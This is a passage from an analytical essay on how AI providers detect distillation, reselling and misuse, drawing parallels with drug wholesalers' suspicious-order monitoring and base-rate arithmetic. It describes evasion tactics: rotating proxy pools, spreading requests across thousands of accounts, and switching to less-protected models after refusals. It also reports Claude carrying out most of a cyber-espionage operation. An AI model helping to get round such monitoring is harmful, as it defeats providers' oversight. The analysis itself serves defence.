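| Alibaba | Busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days in June | 273 | 770,609 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 6 |

The busiest accounts sent about 150 times as many requests a day as the least busy ones. Zhipu rotated through its accounts, so each was probably busier on the days it was used than the table shows. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges in total to Zhipu over the same ten days. If these went through the same 273 accounts, each account averaged about 1,100 exchanges a day.

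A short chat with Claude could easily involve more than Moonshot's six requests a day. Even 860 a day is only one request every 100 seconds, which is ordinary for a program. But the total of three million requests a day is nearly a fifth of the average daily traffic from all of the almost 315,000 users on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied.

For five of the laboratories, Anthropic also gives totals for longer periods, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounts for 151 million of these. The combined total is almost 12 times the February total, but this increase is a poor measure of how fast distillation is growing, because the periods differ and Anthropic may also have become better at finding such traffic.

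When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A baseline built from each account's own history has to start over whenever traffic moves to new accounts like this. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which evidently used the same proxy services. A link between two accounts may therefore show that they share a reseller without showing which laboratory is using them.

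Some of the campaigns combined distillation with resale. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models' output, and built systems to collect the exchanges for training. The requests contained confidential material from unconnected people, including an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company and another working for a Russian government agency. Legitimate products also send requests from many unconnected users, so this mixture alone is weak evidence. Requests from a user who clearly believes they are talking to Moonshot's Kimi model would be a much more specific sign.

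Events outside the provider's records can also help. Xiaomi offered developers a free trial of a new model and extended it. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi wanted to collect the developers' conversations and replay them through Claude, partly because most of the replayed traffic began just as the trial was ending. MiniMax's roadmap was similarly useful. But a provider can compare its records with outside events like these only when it already suspects a particular company.

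### Volume signs in the government's advice

In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) urge AI companies to watch volume by monitoring the ratio of subscriptions to usage, new accounts that immediately use the maximum, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise.

The subscription ratio is meant to detect sharing. A flat monthly plan costs the same for one question as for thousands, and the agencies report that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. One person normally stops to sleep, so heavy use around the clock suggests either several people or a program. But one honest subscriber can now keep an account busy overnight by running AI agents.

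A new account that immediately uses as much as it can is a useful sign because spotting it requires no account history. This sign would work against a distiller who replaces closed accounts with new ones, but not against one who spreads six requests a day over thousands of accounts. It would also wrongly flag a business that has just switched from a competitor and brings its full workload on the first day.

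Enterprise-scale throughput is suspicious mainly when the customer is not a large enterprise, such as when a student account uses as many tokens as a bank with 50,000 employees. To spot this, the provider compares usage with what it knows about the customer, but the holder of a fraudulent account may have lied about that. Anthropic said that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited the routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and it tightened verification for all three.

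The agencies' evidence partly corroborates Anthropic's. They accuse StepFun and five companies that Anthropic also named in February or September. The targets they list include OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as well as Claude. This is a broader view than any one supplier has, although the agencies may have relied partly on what the suppliers told them. OpenAI has also drawn attention to distillation since early 2025, and Google published its own account of such campaigns in 2026, according to Anthropic.

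### Demand for one model or skill

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This resembles a buyer insisting on one maker's oxycodone tablets, since both want a particular version of the product. A reseller or distiller has a commercial reason to care which version it gets.

The comparison fails because one maker's tablet can usually replace another's, while a new Claude model may do a customer's job better than the old one. Ordinary developers read the same announcement as MiniMax, and many can switch models by changing a line in their software. Some use a program that chooses a model for them and may switch automatically.

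The value of this sign depends on how many honest customers also switch quickly. Suppose that 1% of accounts are distilling, and half of those move most of their traffic on release day. If 10% of honest accounts also do so, only about 5% of the accounts that switch are distilling. That share rises to about half if just 0.5% of honest accounts switch that day. These percentages are invented, but Anthropic could calculate real ones from its records. Without knowing how many other customers switch as quickly, investigators can use MiniMax's quick switch better as supporting evidence than as a flag.

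A closer parallel to a brand request would be a customer asking for something its stated task does not require. A company that uses Claude to sort support tickets needs each ticket's category and perhaps a short reason. If it asks for a long account of the model's reasoning every time, it is paying for text it has no obvious use for. Anthropic found that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and saved the results for training. Developers also ask for reasoning when looking for errors, but they rarely need it for millions of answers in the same format.

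A customer may also prefer a model because its safeguards are weaker. Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after safeguards degraded the attempt. Its employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another US company's model, which they considered less well protected. A provider that looked only for customers rushing to the newest model would miss this switch. A move to an older model right after a series of refusals might be a better sign, but honest customers would also leave a model that wrongly refused their requests, and many choose older models because they cost less.

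### Detecting copying from the requests

Anthropic has built classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, to recognise distillation from the requests themselves. It also uses what it calls behavioural fingerprinting and tools for finding coordinated activity across many accounts. When it is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts.

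Anthropic has also made Claude's answers less useful to copy. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning instead of showing it in full, and newer safeguards make it harder to recover the original. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that its new methods have reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction stated as a ratio.

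This is the most encouraging result so far, but it does not measure how well Anthropic can pick out diverting customers. If Anthropic makes an answer worthless for training, it reduces the harm without having to know who asked. The measured reduction also depends on recognising distillers' traffic, so a laboratory that Anthropic has not noticed would be missing from both the earlier and later figures. A distiller may also go elsewhere, as Zhipu did.

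The October classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). They can still block legitimate requests, and the customer may have to pay for these without getting an answer. If the rate applies to individual requests and is close to 0.1%, a company sending 10,000 legitimate requests a day could have around ten blocked. A single blocked request is therefore no reason to suspect an account. A provider would have to look at how many of an account's requests the classifier blocks, and whether they have anything in common.

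Classifiers for harmful content also have published error rates. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which Claude gives a short safety assessment of the conversation after each of its answers. The assessment records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

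The test used the stronger classifier as the standard, so harmful conversations that both systems missed do not lower the 78%. Since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found. It takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to add a few words. But it judges one conversation at a time, and a distillation prompt can look ordinary until a provider sees thousands like it.

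### Prohibited use by a single customer

A customer who asks for help with a weapon or a cyberattack may need only a few answers, so the content of the requests should matter more than their number. The published cases largely support this, but content alone was often not enough.

In May 2026, a biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes severe and lasting pain, in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. Anthropic investigated because of the subject and because a military institute was due to do the work, although the applicants appeared to be civilians. It found that the request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access from countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

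In this case, the content of the requests first caused concern, and information about the institution added to it. The number of requests seems to have played no part. In a second case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Even 3,000 messages in a month would be only 100 a day, which would not stand out among programmers. The researcher used two of Anthropic's weaker models because the classifiers on the stronger ones block this kind of work.

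In a third case, someone used Claude to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The new account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Its operator had logged in through some of the same proxies as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The message volume and shared proxies were signs that the account was being resold, but neither could have singled out the one customer working on viruses. The classifiers also did not block the application, which focused on weakening a virus and had legitimate uses.

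Two other researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins that might lead to new painkillers but also new poisons. The biological classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic designed it to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the researchers for using Claude from regions it does not serve, a rule it could enforce without deciding what the research was for. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably recognise intent in such technical work, and that providers also need information about the customer and the institution.

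However, searching by institution produces many harmless matches. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some of the rest could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A flag based only on the institution would have low precision for dangerous research, even if all of them had broken the rules on where customers may use Claude.

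Fraud can be hard to detect even with full access to the conversations. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play thousands of fictional people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people. That rate, about 94 messages per person or seven a day, would be normal for an honest companion app of the same size. The instructions to Claude also resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Anthropic learned about it from evidence outside the conversations, such as developer documents describing features that hid how the apps worked from app-store reviewers. The studio had bought access through resellers, and Anthropic notes that its broader checks for account abuse often shut down accounts of that kind.

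Remote-worker fraud presents a similar problem. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean IT workers who used AI to get and keep jobs under false pretences. Such a worker can ask for the same help with the same code as an honest colleague, so token counts and requests to fix a program may not reveal that the worker has lied about who they are.

Cyberattacks leave more evidence in the content. Anthropic attributed one espionage operation to a group with Russian state links after considering an operator's language and online handle, the group's methods and its choice of targets. It found more than 20 targeted organisations in the group's plans and live operations. Volume is harder to interpret, because attackers increasingly let AI agents do the work. Zhang and colleagues recount the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated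 cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in which attackers tried to break into roughly thirty organisations and Claude carried out most of the operation on its own. Agents can generate many requests quickly, but a firm testing its clients' security might too.

Comparing an account's use with its own history may work best for stolen API keys, because a stolen key, unlike a newly created fraudulent account, normally has a record of honest use. In one of the September cases, criminals used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a key's owner usually used 20 million tokens a month and the thief added 50 million, the total of 70 million would exceed three times the old average. If the owner usually used a billion, the extra 50 million would fall within normal variation. A provider could improve its chances of detecting the theft by also watching for changes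 in the kind of work or where the requests come from.

These cases are all unusual. Anthropic chose its September examples because they were notable and new, and describes them as untypical of misuse. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). The 24,000 accounts in the February announcement equal less than 2% of that number, and the signs that led to the great majority of bans may be quite different.

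### What the accused and the critics reply

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the February accusations. China's commerce ministry responded to the US agencies in September. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state newspaper Global Times, that a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US, and accused Washington of a double standard.

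The ministry is right that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself, and Anthropic agrees. They disagree about permission. Breaking a supplier's terms is not necessarily a crime, and "attack" is a loaded word for asking a model questions and paying for the answers. But using false identities and stolen payment cards would be wrong however the answers were used. Anthropic is also open to the charge of hypocrisy, since AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing. Fortune (2026) mentioned the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement alongside the February accusations.

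Critics also question how much the copying matters. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. A laboratory that lacks a training process for some skill can improve quickly by distilling the leading model, but most distillation is "rather benign" and uses a model to clean up and refine existing data. The US agencies, by contrast, call distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

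Counting exchanges cannot settle this, because one well-chosen example may teach a model more than a thousand routine ones. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. That supports its case, but Anthropic has an interest in the answer, since in February it used the same campaigns to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips.

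The attributions are difficult for outsiders to judge. Metadata that matches a named researcher is fairly strong evidence that someone at a laboratory used an account, but a few employees using Claude for their own work could leave the same trace. Millions of exchanges with a common structure are much harder to explain that way. The shared proxy pools also complicate attribution, since a provider that assigned a whole pool to its largest user would count other users' requests against that laboratory. A false identity is reason enough to close an account, whoever is behind it, but correct attribution matters a great deal to a company that is publicly named.

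## How many flags would be false, and could a provider clear them?

If few customers divert access, even an accurate rule will mostly flag honest customers. Whether the rule is useful then depends on what the provider can find out about an account after flagging it.

### The base-rate sum

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are diverting access, a base rate of 0.01%. Its rule catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. That makes 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of the 10,089 flags are correct. Investigators would have to clear about 111 legitimate accounts for every diverting one they found.

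Catching more of the diverting accounts would barely raise precision, which would still be only 1% if the rule caught all 100. To reach 50% precision with 90 correct flags, the rule could wrongly flag at most 90 of the other 999,900 accounts, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

A false-positive rate of 1% isn't especially pessimistic, since Zhang and colleagues tested Claude's assessments of its own conversations at that rate. Anthropic's October classifiers for distillation have a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and applied to accounts, there would be about 1,000 false flags, and precision would be 8%.

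A company with billions of dollars in revenue could afford to review the flags. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), a paper on evaluating fraud models, allows an hour of an analyst's time per alert. At that rate, five or six people could review 10,089 flags in a year. If the rule raised as many new flags every month, the provider would need more than 60 people. But the reviews would be useful only if an analyst could tell in an hour whether an account was one of the 90 that are diverting access.

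### Adding a second check

The effect of further evidence is easiest to see in odds. Before any flag, the odds that an account is diverting are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by *d* ÷ *f*, the share of diverting accounts that the rule catches divided by its false-positive rate. Here that is 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90. A second, independent check multiplies the odds again:

odds after both flags = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (*d*₁ ÷ *f*₁) × (*d*₂ ÷ *f*₂).

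If the second check has the same error rates as the first, it will confirm 81 of the 90 true flags and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. The share of flags that are true rises from 0.9% to 45%. A third check of the same quality would leave 73 true flags and one false one. But each check also misses some diverting accounts, so after three checks the provider would have missed 27 of the 100.

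This works only if the checks wrongly flag different honest accounts. A start-up that has just launched a popular product may grow quickly, have little history and suddenly need much longer answers, so three checks based on these signs would all flag it for the same reason. If half of the honest accounts flagged by the first check also failed the second, about 5,000 false flags would remain, and precision would be 1.6%.

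The result also depends heavily on the assumed base rate:

| Diverting accounts per million | Precision after one flag | Precision after two independent flags | False-positive rate at which one flag gives 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 45% | 0.009% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 89% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 99% | 0.9% |
| 50,000 | 83% | Over 99% | 4.7% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. Anthropic attributes 5% to 7% of its revenue to customers who broke its rules, but that figure measures revenue rather than accounts and covers every kind of violation. Even a provider would find it hard to measure a very low base rate. If it thoroughly investigated 10,000 randomly chosen accounts and the true rate was 0.01%, it would expect to find one diverting account and would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none.

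A provider can raise the base rate of diversion by searching a smaller group of accounts. Diversion is probably much more common among new accounts that share a payment card with a banned account than among all customers. A rule that would produce too many false flags across a million accounts might work well on a few thousand accounts of this kind.

### Alerts at banks

Banks have dealt with false flags for decades because they have to monitor payments for money laundering and report suspicious activity. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts are false. Swift, the interbank messaging network, estimates about 70% to 95%.

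A survey in the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* found that participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. These figures only approximate the share of flags that were correct, because banks may report innocent customers and law enforcement may not follow up on reports about guilty ones.

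The reports can still be useful. According to the ABA Banking Journal, more than 87% of the cases that US tax investigators recommended for prosecution over two years had a related bank filing. The share of FBI investigations linked to filings ranged from 16% to 40%, depending on the crime. Some of these links may be incidental, because banks file over 25 million reports a year, mostly routine ones about large cash transactions. But an investigator who already has a suspect can search past reports, even if few of them would have started a case.

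Some bank alerts are also much more precise. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who let others move illicit money through their accounts. The share of alerts that proved useful rose from 61% under the bank's old rules to 89% under the new system. Even the old rules combined customer profiles, transactions, other account activity and links between accounts. Money mules fairly closely resemble resellers, since both lend an approved account to strangers. The result suggests that a narrow target and several kinds of evidence can overcome a low base rate, although it doesn't show how many mules the system missed.

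A test can overstate a system's precision if suspicious accounts are more common in the test data than in use. In *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics*, one model flagged 60% of suspicious accounts and 15% of harmless ones, with a precision of 50%. But 20% of the accounts in its synthetic test data were suspicious. If only 0.01% were, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.04%, or one true flag in 2,500. A provider that publishes a precision figure should therefore also publish the share of suspicious accounts in its test data.

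### How Masters was supposed to clear an order

Masters Pharmaceutical, the wholesaler whose program held orders above a pharmacy's six-month maximum, also had a written procedure for investigating those orders. It introduced both after paying $500,000 in 2009 to settle a DEA accusation that it supplied rogue internet pharmacies.

Pillard describes four main steps in the procedure. First, an employee had to call the pharmacy, ask for an explanation and write it down. Second, the employee had to verify the explanation independently. Third, the employee had to obtain a utilisation report, which listed all the medicines, controlled or not, that the pharmacy had dispensed in the past month. Fourth, the employee had to review the pharmacy's entire file, including past orders, survey answers and any site visits. Masters could ship the order only if it fitted the utilisation report and the file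 was consistent with a legitimate business. Otherwise, Masters had to refuse the order and report it to the DEA.

These steps could work as a second check because they bring in information that the order does not contain. For example, Englewood Specialty Pharmacy told Masters in September 2008 that 30% of the prescriptions it filled were for controlled drugs, but its utilisation report showed nearly 70%. Two months later, a consultant who visited the pharmacy reported that it seemed to be doing more narcotics business than it admitted. Another customer, Medical Plaza, bought oxycodone from Masters for $39 and received $32 for it from insurers. It was unclear how the pharmacy could make a profit unless some buyers were paying much more than insurers did.

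On hundreds of occasions, Masters' staff neither reported a held order nor did the work needed to clear it. They deleted some orders and reduced others to within the limit. City View Pharmacy said it ordered so much because it served two small nursing homes and was near a medical centre, but nobody at Masters recorded the homes' names or how many residents they had. Employees approved other orders "with reservation" and shipped them anyway.

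An explanation that nobody verifies barely changes the odds of diversion. If honest and diverting pharmacies are equally able to offer a plausible story, *d* ÷ *f* is 1 and the odds stay the same. Masters' staff sometimes justified an order by saying it was within the pharmacy's limit, although the program had held it for exceeding that limit.

Reducing an order keeps some pills off the market, but it also hides the pharmacy's attempt to buy them, which Pillard considered powerful evidence of illegal business.

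### What the court decided about unexplained orders

Masters argued that its program held many innocent orders, but the court accepted the DEA's view that each held order was suspicious until somebody cleared it. Masters could report an order and refuse to ship it without investigating, but it had to investigate properly before shipping. The DEA revoked the company's registration in 2015 because its staff had often neither reported held orders nor cleared them properly.

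DEA's *Masters Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Decision and Order* (2015) explains that a suspicion requires less than probable cause, the standard for an arrest, so the ruling does not mean that the pharmacies diverted every order Masters held. Although an unusual quantity was enough to require an explanation, the head of the agency agreed with the administrative law judge that the volume of Masters' sales to Florida pharmacies did not prove that those pharmacies were likely to be diverting drugs.

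AI companies have no equivalent legal duty, but the same distinction would be useful to them. Of the 10,089 accounts flagged in the example, 9,999 belong to honest customers. A provider could reasonably treat all the flagged accounts as suspicious until cleared if customers only had to answer a question, but suspending their access while they waited would do serious harm.

### Reviewing a flagged API account

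Each of Masters' steps has a rough counterpart for an API account:

| Masters' step | What an AI provider could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Call the pharmacy | Ask the customer what changed | A reseller can prepare an answer |
| Verify the explanation | Check the business's registration, website, owners and payment details | A real company can serve as a front |
| Obtain a utilisation report | Run classifiers on the requests and read a sample | The provider may not be able to see them, or they may look ordinary |
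| Review the file and site visits | Review past use, earlier flags and links to banned accounts | A new account has almost no file |

Masters had to ask the pharmacy for its dispensing records, but an AI provider that stores requests already has everything the account sent. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes the usual process, in which classifiers and other automated systems identify content that may break the rules, and staff may then review it.

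But the provider often doesn't know who wrote the requests. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one of its end users, to each request. OpenAI recommends creating the code by scrambling the user's name or email address, so that OpenAI can follow one person's activity without learning who they are. Identifiers are optional, and OpenAI has to trust the company to assign them honestly. A reseller could send the same code for all its users, or a new one with every request.

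OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a programme that reviews customers before giving them fuller access to its models for security work. Each approval covers a particular organisation, project and model. Reviewing ordinary accounts this way would be expensive, but refusing a customer at this stage does not break a product that already depends on the model.

### Requests that a provider cannot read

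Some customers have contracts under which the provider does not keep their requests. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring records, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, but customers it approves for zero data retention can have their content left out of them. Anthropic offers similar agreements but keeps the results of its safety classifiers, according to its privacy centre. It could therefore see that an account had triggered a classifier 50 times, but nobody could read the requests to check whether the classifier was wrong.

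In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with such agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. For customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the data stayed with the cloud company.

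Many regulated businesses could not accept this. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Less than three months after introducing the rule, Anthropic agreed to let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until it had a replacement ready.

Both companies are now developing ways to search for misuse without reading customers' data themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing. The content stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with a key that only the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content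 if it wants to appeal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, in which flags go directly to the customer's staff and no one at Anthropic has to review them.

This arrangement works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose API key has been stolen will want to know, and it can judge better than Anthropic whether the traffic is its own. The arrangement works much less well if the customer is diverting access, because the suspect then receives the alert and decides what to disclose. Masters would have had the same problem if it had asked Englewood's pharmacist to decide whether Englewood's orders were legitimate.

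Customers need approval for these arrangements, so thousands of accounts under false names are unlikely to get them. The greater risk is an established company that qualifies and later resells access or distills the model. OpenAI reserves the right to require retention for a specific customer to use particular models, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then review flagged content. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a dishonest customer time to stop or move elsewhere.

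Appeals are also harder when the provider cannot see the evidence. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on such systems, lists appeals among the unsolved challenges. An honest customer may be legally unable to share the conversation that would clear it, and a dishonest one can choose harmless examples to share.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

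Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, appeals it receives and bans it overturns. Most totals in the table come from its reports for late 2024, early 2025, late 2025 and early 2026. The appeals and reversals for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that cites Anthropic.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
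| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have started banning on weaker evidence, become more willing to admit mistakes, or faced a different mix of accounts, but the totals don't show which.

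They also give only a very rough idea of how many bans were wrong. In early 2026, Anthropic overturned 0.4% of its bans. That would be the error rate if everyone it banned by mistake had appealed and won. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the rate would be about 11%, or 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is probably well below 11%, because an honest customer has more reason to appeal than someone who opened a hundred fake accounts. But it could still be above 0.4%, because some honest customers give up and a reviewer can wrongly reject an appeal.

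None of this measures a threshold's precision. The totals combine API customers with individual users of the chat service, and bans for dangerous requests with bans for opening an account in an unsupported country. They also leave out every account that Anthropic flagged and then cleared. *Transparency & content moderation* describes OpenAI's appeals process but gives no comparable totals.

### Question, slow, verify or suspend

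One mistaken suspension can stop a whole company's work. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology firm. The firm complained that it received no explanation and could appeal only through a web form (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the suspension was apparently a false positive. Employees lost access to important workflows and data, according to an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). If a suspended company sold a product built on the API, its customers would lose access too, much as patients went without medicine when a distributor blocked their pharmacy's orders.

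A simple calculation shows when immediate suspension is worth this risk. Let *p* be the precision of the flag, *D* the harm that suspending a diverting account would prevent during a review, and *C* the cost of suspending an honest one. Suspension does more good than harm if

*D* ÷ *C* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

At a precision of 0.9%, the harm prevented must be at least 111 times the harm done to an honest customer. At 45%, after two independent checks, it must be only about 1.2 times as large. A milder response does less harm to an honest customer (a lower *C*), so a provider can justify it with weaker evidence, as long as it still prevents some of the harm.

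OpenAI already uses a series of responses to API requests that might involve dangerous biology or chemistry. According to its safety documentation, it may first delay an answer while it runs further checks. An organisation that repeatedly exceeds high-risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. When a customer sends safety identifiers for its end users, OpenAI can block a single user without cutting off the others. But it currently has no way to unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block could be permanent.

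A provider could also answer with a weaker model. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic accepted that this would affect more routine coding requests. It had agreed in June to tell users about downgrades, after complaints that it was making them silently (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Silent downgrades make it harder for a distiller to learn what triggers the classifier, but they also prevent honest customers from appealing, because those customers don't know a decision was made.

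Seven days' warning would be far too long for a large distillation campaign. A distiller working at the rate of Alibaba's busiest day could collect 21 million exchanges in that time. A provider could instead hold the account at its previous level of use while it asks questions. This would resemble Masters' practice of reducing orders, except that the provider would record the attempted increase and investigate it. An honest start-up would still suffer if the limit took effect on launch day, so the provider would need to respond within hours.

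Holding usage steady would do nothing about a campaign that sends six requests a day through each of 5,000 accounts. Verification is more promising there, because an honest customer has to prove its identity only once, while the campaign's operator needs 5,000 convincing identities. Forged documents and AI-written answers have made false identities cheaper to produce, but a large number of them are still more likely to share a phone number, an address or a payment card, which gives the provider new links to investigate.

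## Can one supplier see enough of a customer?

A customer who buys from several suppliers can stay under each supplier's threshold while buying far more in total than any one of them would accept. In the drug trade, distributors, manufacturers and the DEA have spent years trying to see that total. AI companies face the same problem, but they have fewer legal duties and less protection when they share what they know.

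### A pharmacy with three distributors

Suppose similar pharmacies each buy 5,000 doses of a drug a month and one pharmacy wants 18,000. If it orders them all from one distributor, it exceeds both McKesson's old fixed limit of 8,000 and the DEA manual's limit of three times the average, 15,000. If it orders 6,000 from each of three distributors, each order is below both limits. A pharmacy with *n* distributors that each allow *L* doses a month can buy *nL* doses without exceeding any distributor's limit.

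A limit based on the pharmacy's own history doesn't help much, because a new distributor has no history to use.

Honest pharmacies also commonly use several distributors. Organisations GAO interviewed said buyers do this to protect themselves against supply disruptions and price changes. The number of suppliers is therefore weak evidence of diversion unless the total quantity is also known.

A distributor can ask the pharmacy for more information. *Cardinal Health's Controlled Substance Monitoring Program (CSMP) Overview* (Lindahl and Watson, 2024) explains that Cardinal identifies every distributor a prospective customer uses and reviews 90 days of its dispensing records. Like the utilisation reports that Masters required, those records should show all 18,000 doses even if Cardinal would supply only a third of them. But a pharmacist who sells tablets illegally will not record the sales.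 To detect them, someone has to compare the pharmacy's dispensing records with its total purchases from all its distributors.

### What the DEA and the manufacturers can see

The DEA can do much of that comparison because about 1,250 companies report their transactions to its ARCOS database. John Hammergren, then McKesson's chief executive, told Congress in 2018 that "only DEA has visibility over the entire landscape". Critics were blaming his company for not noticing what its customers were doing, so he had an interest in saying this, but no distributor had comparable data.

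Even ARCOS has gaps. According to DEA's *Supply Chain Conference 2024* (2024), it covers only Schedules I and II, the narcotics in Schedule III and a few other drugs. It doesn't cover distributors' sales of the sedative alprazolam, and the quarterly reports arrive late.

The DEA publishes area totals from the database, such as the quantity of each drug sold by ZIP code in 2025, which appears in its *ARCOS Drug Retail Summary Reports*. A distributor can use these totals to calculate an area average that includes its competitors' sales, which is a better peer baseline than an average of its own customers alone. The totals don't show which pharmacy in the area is buying too much.

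Manufacturers can also learn about a pharmacy's purchases from the discounts they give. A manufacturer may agree to let a pharmacy buy a $100 bottle for $80. The distributor buys the bottle for $100, sells it to the pharmacy for $80 and claims the other $20 from the manufacturer. This claim, called a chargeback, identifies the pharmacy and the quantity, so the manufacturer can add up the pharmacy's purchases of its tablets across all distributors.

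Mallinckrodt, a large maker of generic oxycodone, had chargeback records that showed the same buyers purchasing from several distributors. In a 2017 settlement with the Justice Department, it paid $35 million and agreed to use such data to look for suspicious sales further down the supply chain.

Chargebacks arrive after the sale, cover only one manufacturer's products and omit purchases made without a negotiated discount. A pharmacy can therefore avoid notice by spreading its orders across several manufacturers as well as several distributors. This is harder if its customers insist on one manufacturer's tablet. Each distributor might see only a modest share of the pharmacy's orders, but the tablet's manufacturer could see nearly all of them.

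### The totals that Congress opened to distributors

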